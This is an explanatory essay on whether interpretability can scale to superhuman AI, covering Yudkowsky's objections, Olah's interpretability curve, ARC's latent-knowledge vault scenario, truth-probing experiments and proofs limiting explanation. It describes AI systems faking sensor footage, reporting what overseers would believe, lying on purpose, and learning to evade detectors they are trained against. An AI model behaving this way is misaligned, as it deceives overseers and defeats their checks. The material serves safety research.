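# The objection that interpretability cannot scale to superhuman or alien machine cognition

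## The objection and the terms needed to judge it

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network represents and computes, using its internal states as well as its outputs. Researchers pursue it partly from curiosity and partly for safety, because an AI system's answers can mislead and its internal states may provide a second source of evidence about what it is doing. According to the objection that interpretability cannot scale, the work may succeed on today's systems but will fail on systems more capable than people, where it matters most for safety. Such a system may think in concepts that people lack, pack its concepts more tightly as it gets larger, and outgrow the tools built to study it.

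### A small network, read from the inside

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It turns an input, such as a sentence, into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them layer after layer, and produces an output, such as the next word. The multipliers are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them over many examples, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. The intermediate results are the activations, which change with every input. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that researchers can see all of these numbers but "just don't know what any of it means."

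Ordinary software is different because a person wrote each line for a purpose. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained every number in it. Nobody can do that for a modern language model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, borrows a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah to say that such models are "grown" more than built.

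A study of the board game Othello, in which two players place discs and flip each other's, shows what reading a network can look like. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict the next move in a game from a list of earlier moves, such as E3, D3, C4. They gave it no board or rules. According to The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, the trained model made an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained one.

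The network might have managed this by learning statistical patterns in the lists, or by keeping track of the board. To find out, Li and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one property from a network's activations, in this case what occupies a given square. The probes worked, so the activations contained information about the state of the board. A property that a network represents internally in this way is called a feature, and it is often a direction in the space of activations. Features can be quite abstract. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah describes a unit in an image model that responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow", and the words "lemon" and "banana".

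A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. Li and colleagues therefore tried steering, which means changing activations along a chosen direction to see how behaviour changes. They altered the activations until the probes read a slightly different position, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. An article on the news site The Decoder retells the experiment with a crow that calls out Othello moves using its own board. When someone rearranges that board, the crow's next call is legal only in the new position. The article also lists what the crow does not represent, such as what makes a move good.

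Reading a model's thinking in the full sense would mean doing this for a large model and for questions that nobody has framed in advance. Framing the questions was easy for Othello because the researchers knew the rules and could label every square, and a probe can learn only a property that somebody can label. Even so, Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe to recover the board. A linear probe is enough if the discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white", because the network represents discs relative to the player whose turn it is. This is a mild case of ontology mismatch, in which a model divides the world into different categories from those people use. People can easily understand the network's categories here, but the objection concerns cases where they could not.

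### Yudkowsky's version

The best-known statement of the objection is part of Yudkowsky's 2022 *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system at least about as broadly capable as a person. His organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hosts a revised version dated May 2025.

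Point 25 on the list is that nobody knows what is going on in the "giant inscrutable matrices", and that graphs of where a layer focuses its attention do not help determine whether the system was planning to kill people.

Points 28 to 30 are about checking what a system produces, and they would hold even if every activation were correctly labeled. A system smarter than its overseers will search through options that would never occur to them (28). Its outputs affect a world that nobody fully understands, so people can't tell from inspecting the outputs whether the consequences will be good (29). Any plan powerful enough to be worth asking for will rely on facts that people did not know, since otherwise they could have made the plan themselves (30). Yudkowsky argues that if people can foresee every effect of a system's actions in some field, the system is much weaker than they are in that field.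 Elsewhere on the list he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study all of it and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics that nobody had yet learned.

In point 33, Yudkowsky goes further and expects the thoughts encoded in the numbers to be "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and hard to translate into human terms. He wrote this of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, so the claim covers existing systems as well as future ones. He later distinguished between kinds of concepts. He expects a machine's concepts to match human ones fairly well for things like electrons, less well for actions and what they make possible, and worst for concepts that depend on the thinker's own make-up, such as "easy to understand". The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees with him about how large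 the mismatch will be, but wrote in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) that if it is large, interpretability would offer at best weak correlations that fail to generalize.

Yudkowsky's objection is largely about timing. He writes that ordinary human science could solve every difficulty on the list if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. For decades, he notes, most neural networks used a complicated function called the sigmoid, until researchers took up the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and works much better. He expects the working solutions in AI safety to be just as simple in hindsight, but fears that a fatal mistake with a powerful system will come before anyone finds them. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, disputes the timing. Speaking to Wiblin in December 2025, he accepted some risk at the moment when systems first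 become able to take over, but held that researchers can already iterate on interpretability and the oversight of superhuman systems.

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated the points one at a time in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), and their views varied from point to point. Of the interpretability points, they agreed most on 28, the large space of options. Those who commented on 25 mostly accepted it as a description of the present, and some thought that understanding would improve. Points 30 and 33 divided them. One respondent rejected 30 because verifying a plan is easier than generating one. On 33, one agreed "for highly intelligent AI", while another disagreed outright and expected natural abstractions, concepts that many kinds of mind would learn because of how the world is structured. Eight colleagues are not a representative sample of the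 field, and according to the write-up, people often accepted a point while doubting how much it mattered for risk.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, an optimist, offered a more detailed picture of how interpretability might fail. He led OpenAI's interpretability team before he helped to found Anthropic. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) described a graph that Olah liked to use, with the strength of a model on the horizontal axis and the ease of interpreting it on the vertical axis.

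The curve starts high, since anyone can read the coefficients of a very simple model such as a linear regression. It then drops because middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts their tasks require and rely on confused approximations. The curve climbs again as capacity increases. Olah found InceptionV1, an image classifier, more interpretable than the weaker AlexNet, for example. The climb ends around human-level performance, and the curve falls again beyond that point, where concepts stay crisp but become alien. Hubinger suspected that this second fall happens because an unaided person is doing the interpreting. He thought the curve might level off or keep rising if AI amplified the overseer's abilities.

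Olah called the account "pretty accurate" in the comments under Hubinger's post. Asked there about AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's superhuman Go program, he guessed that it has abstractions human players lack and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected the downward slope to consist of abstractions that are very useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more work to master. On this view, the effort needed for understanding rises, perhaps steeply, whereas Yudkowsky's point 33 implies that people could understand little even with great effort.

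Daniel Filan was not convinced when he reviewed the post on the same site about a year later. He wrote that Go players had learned a good deal from watching superhuman programs play, but as far as he knew, nobody had yet learned anything about Go by looking inside one. He added that a familiar concept can still be hard to find. People understand each other's concepts easily, but neuroscientists cannot recover the details of those concepts from a brain's wiring.

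The curve rests on thin evidence, as Olah himself has said. In a comment on the post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he explained that he drew it for a talk in about 2017 as a "vague intuition". He based it on informal observations of image models. A digit classifier with no hidden layer (no intermediate stage between input and output) is easy to understand, and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Larger ones are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is easier than those, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He also offered other explanations, including overfitting, quirks of vision models, and superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap. Nanda doubted that the curve fits language models at all, since tiny language models are fairly easy to interpret, unlike tiny image models.

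Even for image models, the climb may have stopped early. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which one reader of that post cited, compared nine models using more than 120,000 human responses. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the newest seemed harder. All of this evidence concerns the valley and the climb, and there are no measurements of the final fall, on which the objection depends.

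### Three claims and an assumption

Yudkowsky's points and Olah's curve each run several ideas together, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for all.

The comprehension claim is that people lack the concepts needed to read a superhuman system's thinking. Olah answered it in the 80,000 Hours interview with an analogy. The mathematician Richard Hamming had suggested that there may be thoughts people cannot think, just as there are sounds they cannot hear. The designer Bret Victor replied that people cannot hear ultrasound either, yet a microphone wired to an oscilloscope lets them see it. Olah hopes that interpretability tools will do the same for unfamiliar abstractions. The analogy is only partial, because the person at the oscilloscope already has the concept of a sound wave and needs only the signal. Olah granted that past some threshold a system's thoughts might be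 too alien to understand.

The growth claim is that superposition and ontology mismatch get worse as capability rises. But larger networks are not necessarily harder to interpret. Olah told the same interviewer that features often become crisper in larger networks. He also said that networks contain repeated structure, and that his team could simplify the analysis fifty-fold where many units were rotated copies of one curve detector.

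The lag claim is that interpretability tools will always trail the systems they study. In 2021, the largest piece of a network that Olah's group had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how methods that had worked on artificially simple models later failed on real language models. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a success that left them with the same worry. The research lab Transluce asked a small language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it answered 9.11. Some of the strongest activations were related to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In dates and verse numbers, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the work but thought that the same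 fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

He and Soares guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be, and they doubt it will catch up "at the current pace". They once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability, so they evidently think money could change the pace. The "always" in the lag claim is stronger than anything they argue for.

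The completeness assumption is the seldom stated premise that interpretability helps safety only if people can read nearly all of a system's thinking. It is a natural assumption if the goal is full reverse-engineering, the "nuts-and-bolts" explanation that AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* describes and doubts. Olah instead has several goals, which vary in ambition. The most ambitious is to understand everything in a powerful system. A more modest one is to understand one slice of it, such as whether it is currently being manipulative. The least ambitious is to catch some problems with some probability and get the chance to start over. Yudkowsky's own example under point 25 involves a single fact, whether the system was planning to kill people. He wants more than a partial detector partly because, as he argues in point 27, training a model against a detector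 also teaches it to evade the detector.

| | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension claim | Reliable tools isolate the states behind a superhuman system's best decisions, and experts still cannot grasp them after long study | Experts learn a new concept from such a system's internals and perform better with it |
| Growth claim | Across a series of increasingly capable models, the same method explains a shrinking share of behaviour | The share holds steady or rises, or stronger models' features fit human categories better |
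| Lag claim | The wait between a model's release and adequate tools for it lengthens each generation, even with ample funding | Tools carry over to new models with little rework, or improve as the models do |
| Completeness assumption | Auditors who can read most of a model keep missing a dangerous aim in the remainder | Auditors who can read only a little of a model reliably find such an aim in blind tests |

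Any of these can hold without the others. At the right-hand end of Olah's curve, concepts are alien but neatly arranged, so the comprehension claim is true there even if superposition has not grown. A network could also represent millions of everyday ideas with increasing overlap, which would support the growth claim, but people could understand all of those ideas once someone had separated them. Tools could lag behind models whose concepts are familiar and well separated, simply because companies change their designs faster than a small field can adapt. Tools could also keep up and give accurate readings that nobody understands. The completeness assumption is about what safety requires, so facts about networks alone cannot settle it. If it is false, overseers might still detect a system's deception even when all three claims are true of that system.

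## The vault thought experiment: asking a machine what it knows

Someone who leaves a diamond in the care of an AI system may want to know only whether the diamond is still there, without following everything the system computes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), built a thought experiment around this question in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wanted to know how people could get an honest answer from a system that understands the situation better than they do.

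The diamond sits in a "SmartVault", a building full of sensors and machinery too complicated for a person to operate. A prediction model takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and a search procedure picks the actions whose footage scores best. But footage that appears to show a safe diamond scores well even if someone has put a photograph in front of the lens, so a wide enough search may settle on a plan that fakes the footage. Extra cameras would help for a while, but ARC did not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system could find ways around them.

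The prediction model must predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, and it could hardly do that unless its internal calculation somehow accounted for the tampering. In this limited sense, the model knows about the theft. The knowledge is latent because nothing in the footage reveals it. If people could extract it, learning that the diamond was gone would be enough for them to reject the plan, even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked. ARC's proposal therefore never relies on the completeness assumption.

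### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious approach is to add a second output, which ARC calls the reporter, to the prediction model. The reporter uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions about the vault. People train it on easy situations, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough to spot. They hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the model and the people reason with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables, such as "the diamond is in the room" or "the voltage on this wire", and the ways each variable's probability depends on others. Training could then produce either of two reporters. The direct translator looks up the model's own variables and converts them into the variables people use. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the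 actions and predicted footage alone, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief takes it and props up an obvious photograph | A photograph of the diamond | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
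| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera flawlessly | The diamond | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

The training data can include the top three rows but not the bottom one, because people would label that one incorrectly. Both reporters give the same answers on the top three rows, so they earn identical scores and training does not favor the translator. Mistakes in the labels make this worse, because the simulator reproduces them while the translator loses points for correct answers.

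Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised this argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They count an answer as honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator is perfect during training but would make mistakes elsewhere, a method that judges systems only by their behaviour may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator. The second result shows that this risk exists but does not quantify it. It also does not rule out methods that look at more than behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a source of feedback.

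Their proofs assume that the system and its developers use the same variables, so the system can report dishonestly even when people share all of its concepts.

### When "the diamond is in the room" has no counterpart

Ontology mismatch adds a further difficulty. Suppose a person has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The prediction model instead has a variable for every point in space that records what is there. No single variable in the model means "the diamond is in the room", but the translation is easy, since it only requires checking every point in the room and answering yes if the diamond is at one of them.

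Now suppose the model tracks only atoms. None of its variables has the value "diamond", so the translator must search the room for carbon atoms bonded in the right lattice and ignore the carbon in pencils and people. That rule still fails if a thief swaps in another real diamond, because the owner means one particular stone. The translator therefore has to trace the atoms back through time. If the model works with quantum fields, the translator must also settle which patterns in the fields count as atoms. A correct translation may exist at every level, but it becomes longer and less like anything a person would think to write down.

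A decade earlier, de Blanc studied a related problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), in which a machine's goal refers to things that its improved picture of the world no longer contains. In his example, a machine is told to keep a region at a certain temperature, which is defined by the movement of atoms. The machine then adopts a quantum picture that has no clearly defined atoms.

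De Blanc also worked through a case small enough to solve. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five. De Blanc used a program to search for the translation that let each model imitate the other most closely. In the best result, the two ends matched the old ends, and the cells next to them matched the old inner cells. The new middle cell had no single counterpart, and the program split it between the two old inner cells, 0.503 to one and 0.496 to the other. The agent's goal carried over because the right-hand end had a clear match. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the new middle cell would have counted as about half a success.

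De Blanc had complete probability tables for both corridors, and he noted that his method becomes impractical for large models. Nobody has the second table for a neural network. Christiano and colleagues find it useful to picture a clean split between everyday objects and exotic physics, but they think such a split is unlikely. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which a person wouldn't recognise the model's working parts as concepts. In 2021 they thought language models might become less comprehensible as they passed human ability, which is the growth claim.

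### Three proposals and what defeats them

ARC treated the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker looks for any conceivable case in which that method would produce the human simulator.

One family of proposals improves the labels. A person could operate the vault, try to trick other people, and then label the tricks correctly. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get these examples wrong. But the operator can use only tricks that people are able to think of, so a reporter could score perfectly by simulating an extremely thorough person who checks for all of them. It would fail later, when the AI exploited some fact about transistors that nobody knew. The builder might respond by having AI assistants teach people the missing science. The breaker could answer that training a network to make good predictions may take much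 less compute than developing science that people can follow. For example, a successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, might take far less compute to train than a system able to explain why a protein folds as it does. This version of the lag claim is based on compute requirements, so more researchers would not remove the lag.

Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. The translator ought to be simpler than the simulator, because it needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts, while the simulator needs an entire model of human reasoning. The breaker replies that the human model stays the same size while the dictionary grows with the mismatch. With enough layers between the model's variables and "the diamond is in the room", the simulator becomes the simpler of the two. This is the closest the report comes to a mechanism for the growth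 claim, because it ties the danger to the distance between the machine's concepts and ours. ARC concedes that the physics version is not very realistic and could not be extended indefinitely.

The builder can also favour reporters that draw on early stages of the model's calculation. A model that simulates events in order computes the theft before the final footage, so an honest reporter can answer early, while the simulator has to wait for the footage. To defeat this, the breaker imagines a careful thief who rigs the camera first and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so therefore finishes before the honest reporter, but wrongly reports that the stolen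 diamond is safe.

A counterexample of this kind counts even if it is unlikely, as long as it is possible. Christiano and colleagues chose that standard because they feared that a method suited to human-level systems might fail soon after systems passed that level, leaving no time to find another. They still expected significant progress by the end of 2022. The game cannot show which reporter training tends to produce in practice, so researchers turned to experiments on language models to find out.

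### Finding truth without labels

If human labels invite a simulation of human beliefs, one remedy is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the observation that truth obeys logic: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They took yes-or-no questions such as "Is 22+59=237?", wrote out each one with both answers, and recorded the model's activations for the two versions. They then trained a probe to turn each set of activations into a probability of being true, with no information about which answers were correct. For a question whose two versions receive probabilities *p* and *q*, the probe minimises

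(*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving both versions 0.5. Burns and colleagues called the method contrast-consistent search.

Burns and colleagues tested their probe on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of the datasets, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. In one model, placing wrongly answered questions before the real one cut the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe stayed above 82%. The model seemed to retain knowledge that its answers didn't reflect, but Burns and colleagues noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may simply have confused the model. They did not test models that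 were lying.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed that the method's logic does not single out truth. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, by assigning the "yes" version a probability of 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the "no" version the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the formula gives the probe a perfect score. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them.

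Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues showed that the method often detects something other than what the model knows. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and applied the method to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, or chance, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly. When the text included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes detected her opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and nearly half of the probes gave the answer she would have given on new examples where she had not stated a view.

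Alice resembles the human simulator. Representing what many different people believe helps a model predict text, and each person's beliefs may be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency tests to have the same problem. However, they acknowledge that in the film reviews, the probe might have detected only whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.

### Models that answer falsely on purpose

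Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that using labels on easy questions, in the hope that the results would generalize to harder ones, worked fairly well. They trained 96 models, one for each pairing of eight base models with twelve datasets, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the text and to make systematic mistakes when it was "Bob". For example, when "Bob" appeared in an addition problem, the model was trained to give the true sum with its first digit raised by one.

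They trained probes on Alice's examples and tested them on Bob's. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between Bob's false answers and Alice's correct ones. It still recovered 75% when trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The share was higher for more capable base models, which counts against the growth claim, although the largest model had only 12 billion parameters and the questions used everyday concepts.

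The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since taken up an approach that may avoid translation altogether. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to detect when footage of a safe diamond has an unusual internal cause, without identifying the cause. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version by recording the model's normal internal activity on Alice's easy questions and flagging departures from it. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's easy ones with an AUROC of about 0.95. A practical detector would also need a threshold, and the researchers warned that honest answers to unusually hard questions might trigger it too.

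Later results have been mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained with limited supervision generalised reasonably well. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found truth directions reliable mainly for recalled facts, like which country a city is in. They failed when a model had to compute and hold intermediate results, as in multi-step arithmetic. In some early layers, a probe trained on plain statements almost always ranked false statements containing "not" above true ones.

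The type of falsehood also matters. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that were trained on one of five types of truth worked well on the others, but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so a general direction existed, but finding it required labelled examples of each type of lie.

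In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use either no labels or labels only on easy tasks, and found none that was reliable across the tests. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, almost all the methods tracked political leaning instead.

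*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an almost pure example of the tie between the two reporters. A language model was rewarded for telling an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and for telling a rival the opposite. With allies, the truth and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be measuring either one. On conversations with rivals, its AUROC in the model's final layer was 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore did contain the truth, and the first probe scored backwards because its training examples didn't distinguish the truth from the rewarded answer. In several of the models Jayabahu tested, the ally-trained probe worked perfectly in earlier layers. Mallen and colleagues had similarly found that middle layers tracked the truth,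 while later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give.

This is encouraging evidence that knowledge stays readable inside a model that lies, but it is less encouraging for the vault. Jayabahu's successful probe was trained on labelled lies, and the diamond's owner cannot label the thefts that matter. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. When models had to infer the bit themselves, none deceived reliably enough for a test.

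### Did any of the models know more than their overseers?

None of these experiments tested a model that knew something its experimenters could not check. Mallen and colleagues explain that where human experts struggle, researchers have no correct answers to grade the probe against. So they used questions with known answers and ranked them by stand-ins for difficulty, such as the size of the numbers in a sum or how few people live in a city. Canavan and colleagues had the labels but withheld them. The models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) used secrets that they denied having, but the experimenters had planted those secrets.

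The closest approach is *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which reports that a method without labels matched or exceeded human supervision on a variety of tasks. Where it exceeded that supervision, the model evidently contributed something the human labelers did not. But the researchers needed a better standard than the labelers' judgement to discover this, and a vault owner facing a flawless theft has no such standard. Canavan and colleagues warn that methods of this kind could fail in actual use without anyone noticing until the damage was serious.

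All the experiments also used questions about things people already have words for, such as capitals, sums and film reviews. They provide evidence on whether a probe finds the translator or the simulator when people and the network share the concepts, but almost none on ontology mismatch. How often networks arrive at human concepts on their own is a separate empirical question.

A fairer test is possible when the truth becomes known only later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers calculated its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope about one degree from the calculated position. Researchers could similarly record what a probe reads from a model about an unsettled question, commit to that reading, and wait for an observation that settles the question.

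## Formal proofs that explanation has limits

A mathematical proof can cover every network, including ones far more capable than people, while experiments can test only the networks that researchers have. Several recent papers prove limits on explanation. How far they support the objection depends on each proof's assumptions and its definition of an explanation, though people sometimes cite such results as if they proved the objection outright.

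### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Part of their case is a counting argument about the network's states, where a state is one possible combination of activations at a given point in the network's calculation. They define a property broadly, as any set of states. The states in which the model is representing Paris form a property, but so does any arbitrary selection of states.

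A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. A list of all such strings in order of length would eventually reach any given one. If activations are real numbers, there are infinitely many states, and Cantor's theorem implies that no list can contain every set of states. Each set defines a property, the property of being a state in that set, so there are more properties than descriptions, and some properties have no finite description.

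Actual networks store activations with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. If a property is any set of states, a network with *N* states has 2^*N* properties, because each state can be in the set or out of it. Two units that are each on or off have four states and therefore sixteen properties. Suppose a network with these two units lights a warning lamp only when both are on. The lamp tracks one of the sixteen properties, and most of the others play no part in what the network does. With 300 units, there are more states than atoms in the observable universe, and specifying an arbitrary property would take a yes or no for every state. But "Unit 7 is on" is still a property, and describing it takes four words. We can't infer from the number of possible properties which ones training leads a network to use.

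Pierucci and colleagues count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks a regularity and contributes to the model's computation. They treat whether representations without human counterparts exist as an empirical question, and they sketch a research programme for it.

The counting argument also doesn't depend on how capable a system is. A single activation, treated as a real number, has more properties than there are descriptions, and so does the temperature of a cup of tea. No network can compute a property that lacks a finite description, because its code and parameters are a finite description of everything it computes. The problem for real networks is that this description may be billions of numbers long.

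### Complete explanations can be very long

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a theorem about length. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed procedure can use it to calculate, to any desired precision, the probability of every answer the AI might give. They measure the complexity of an answer by its conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the answer when given the question. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, whereas a long string of random digits almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

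Suppose an AI gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *Q*(*y*|*x*), and let *e* be any completely faithful explanation of its behaviour on that question, with a length of |*e*| characters. Let *L* be the largest number of bits needed to encode one character, and *C*(*y*|*x*) the complexity of the answer. The theorem states that there is a constant *c*, the same for every AI, question and answer, such that

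−log *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

The proof uses the explanation as part of a program. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate how probable each answer is and assign shorter codewords to more probable answers. The explanation and the codeword for *y* together identify *y*, so their combined length cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that produces *y*. The codeword takes about −log *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits, and the term with the 2 accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

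The same inequality holds on average over the questions and correct answers an AI encounters. Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. They assume that an interpretable explanation must be short. By their estimate, a person reading day and night would take in about four billion bits a year, while a model with a billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, contains sixteen billion bits.

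Two extreme cases show when the theorem forces an explanation to be long. If the correct answer is always the same string of 1,000 random bits, a perfect AI gives it with probability 1. The first term is then zero, so the explanation must contain roughly 1,000 bits, in effect the string itself. If the correct answer is a fresh sequence of 1,000 coin flips each time, the best an AI can do is give every sequence a probability of 2^−1000. The first term alone is then 1,000, so the explanation can be as short as "all sequences are equally likely". Suzuki and Wang concede that nobody can realistically compute how complex a real environment is. They hypothesize that language is complex enough for the theorem to matter, since text generation worked poorly before large models.

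A program can print any answer by containing it, so an answer's complexity is at most about its own length. For a single question, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, although the shortest faithful explanation may be far longer. Treating many questions as one long question gives a larger bound for the whole system, because a complete explanation must then account for everything the system has memorised.

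But a long explanation need not involve alien concepts. No short program can reproduce a telephone directory, yet anyone can look up an entry and understand it. The theorem therefore gives little support to the comprehension claim. It does show that a complete explanation may be out of reach, which would be a serious problem for interpretability if the completeness assumption were true.

A safety team can avoid the conflict by giving up complete faithfulness, as Suzuki and Wang recommend for most applications, and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter. The diamond's owner would lose nothing, because the owner wants one correct answer and doesn't need the probability of every possible sentence. A team could also accept a weaker substitute model or confine the system to a simple task, but either choice would often defeat the purpose of building the system.

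*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) cites a related theorem from 2025 stating that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. Those inputs might be trivial, or they might include the one phrase that triggers a dangerous hidden behaviour.

### The cost of finding a circuit

A short explanation may exist but be hard to find. Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of a network that produces some behaviour by itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the computation needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network. They analysed multi-layer perceptrons, a basic type of network that also forms part of most language models.

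The obvious way to find a circuit is to try every set of neurons. Fifty neurons have about a quadrillion subsets, and each additional neuron doubles the number. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even if the circuit only has to reproduce the network's output on one input. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. AI systems that search for circuits would face the same obstacle as human researchers.

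| Task | For the inputs supplied | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that reproduces the output | Hard (NP-complete) | Harder still (complete for a class believed to lie above NP) |
| Find a limited number of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard (NP-complete) | Hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP) |
| Find a working circuit and one neuron it cannot do without | Easy (polynomial time) | Unknown |
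| Find neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not to another | Easy (polynomial time) | Unknown |

The difference between the two columns matters for safety. A circuit can match the network on every test input but differ from it on others, and Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain why some published circuits looked faithful until researchers tried them on other data. Even a question about a narrow subject like lying can be hard, because whether a system will ever lie depends on its behavior on all inputs, and not only on the one input that matters when asking if it is lying in a particular conversation.

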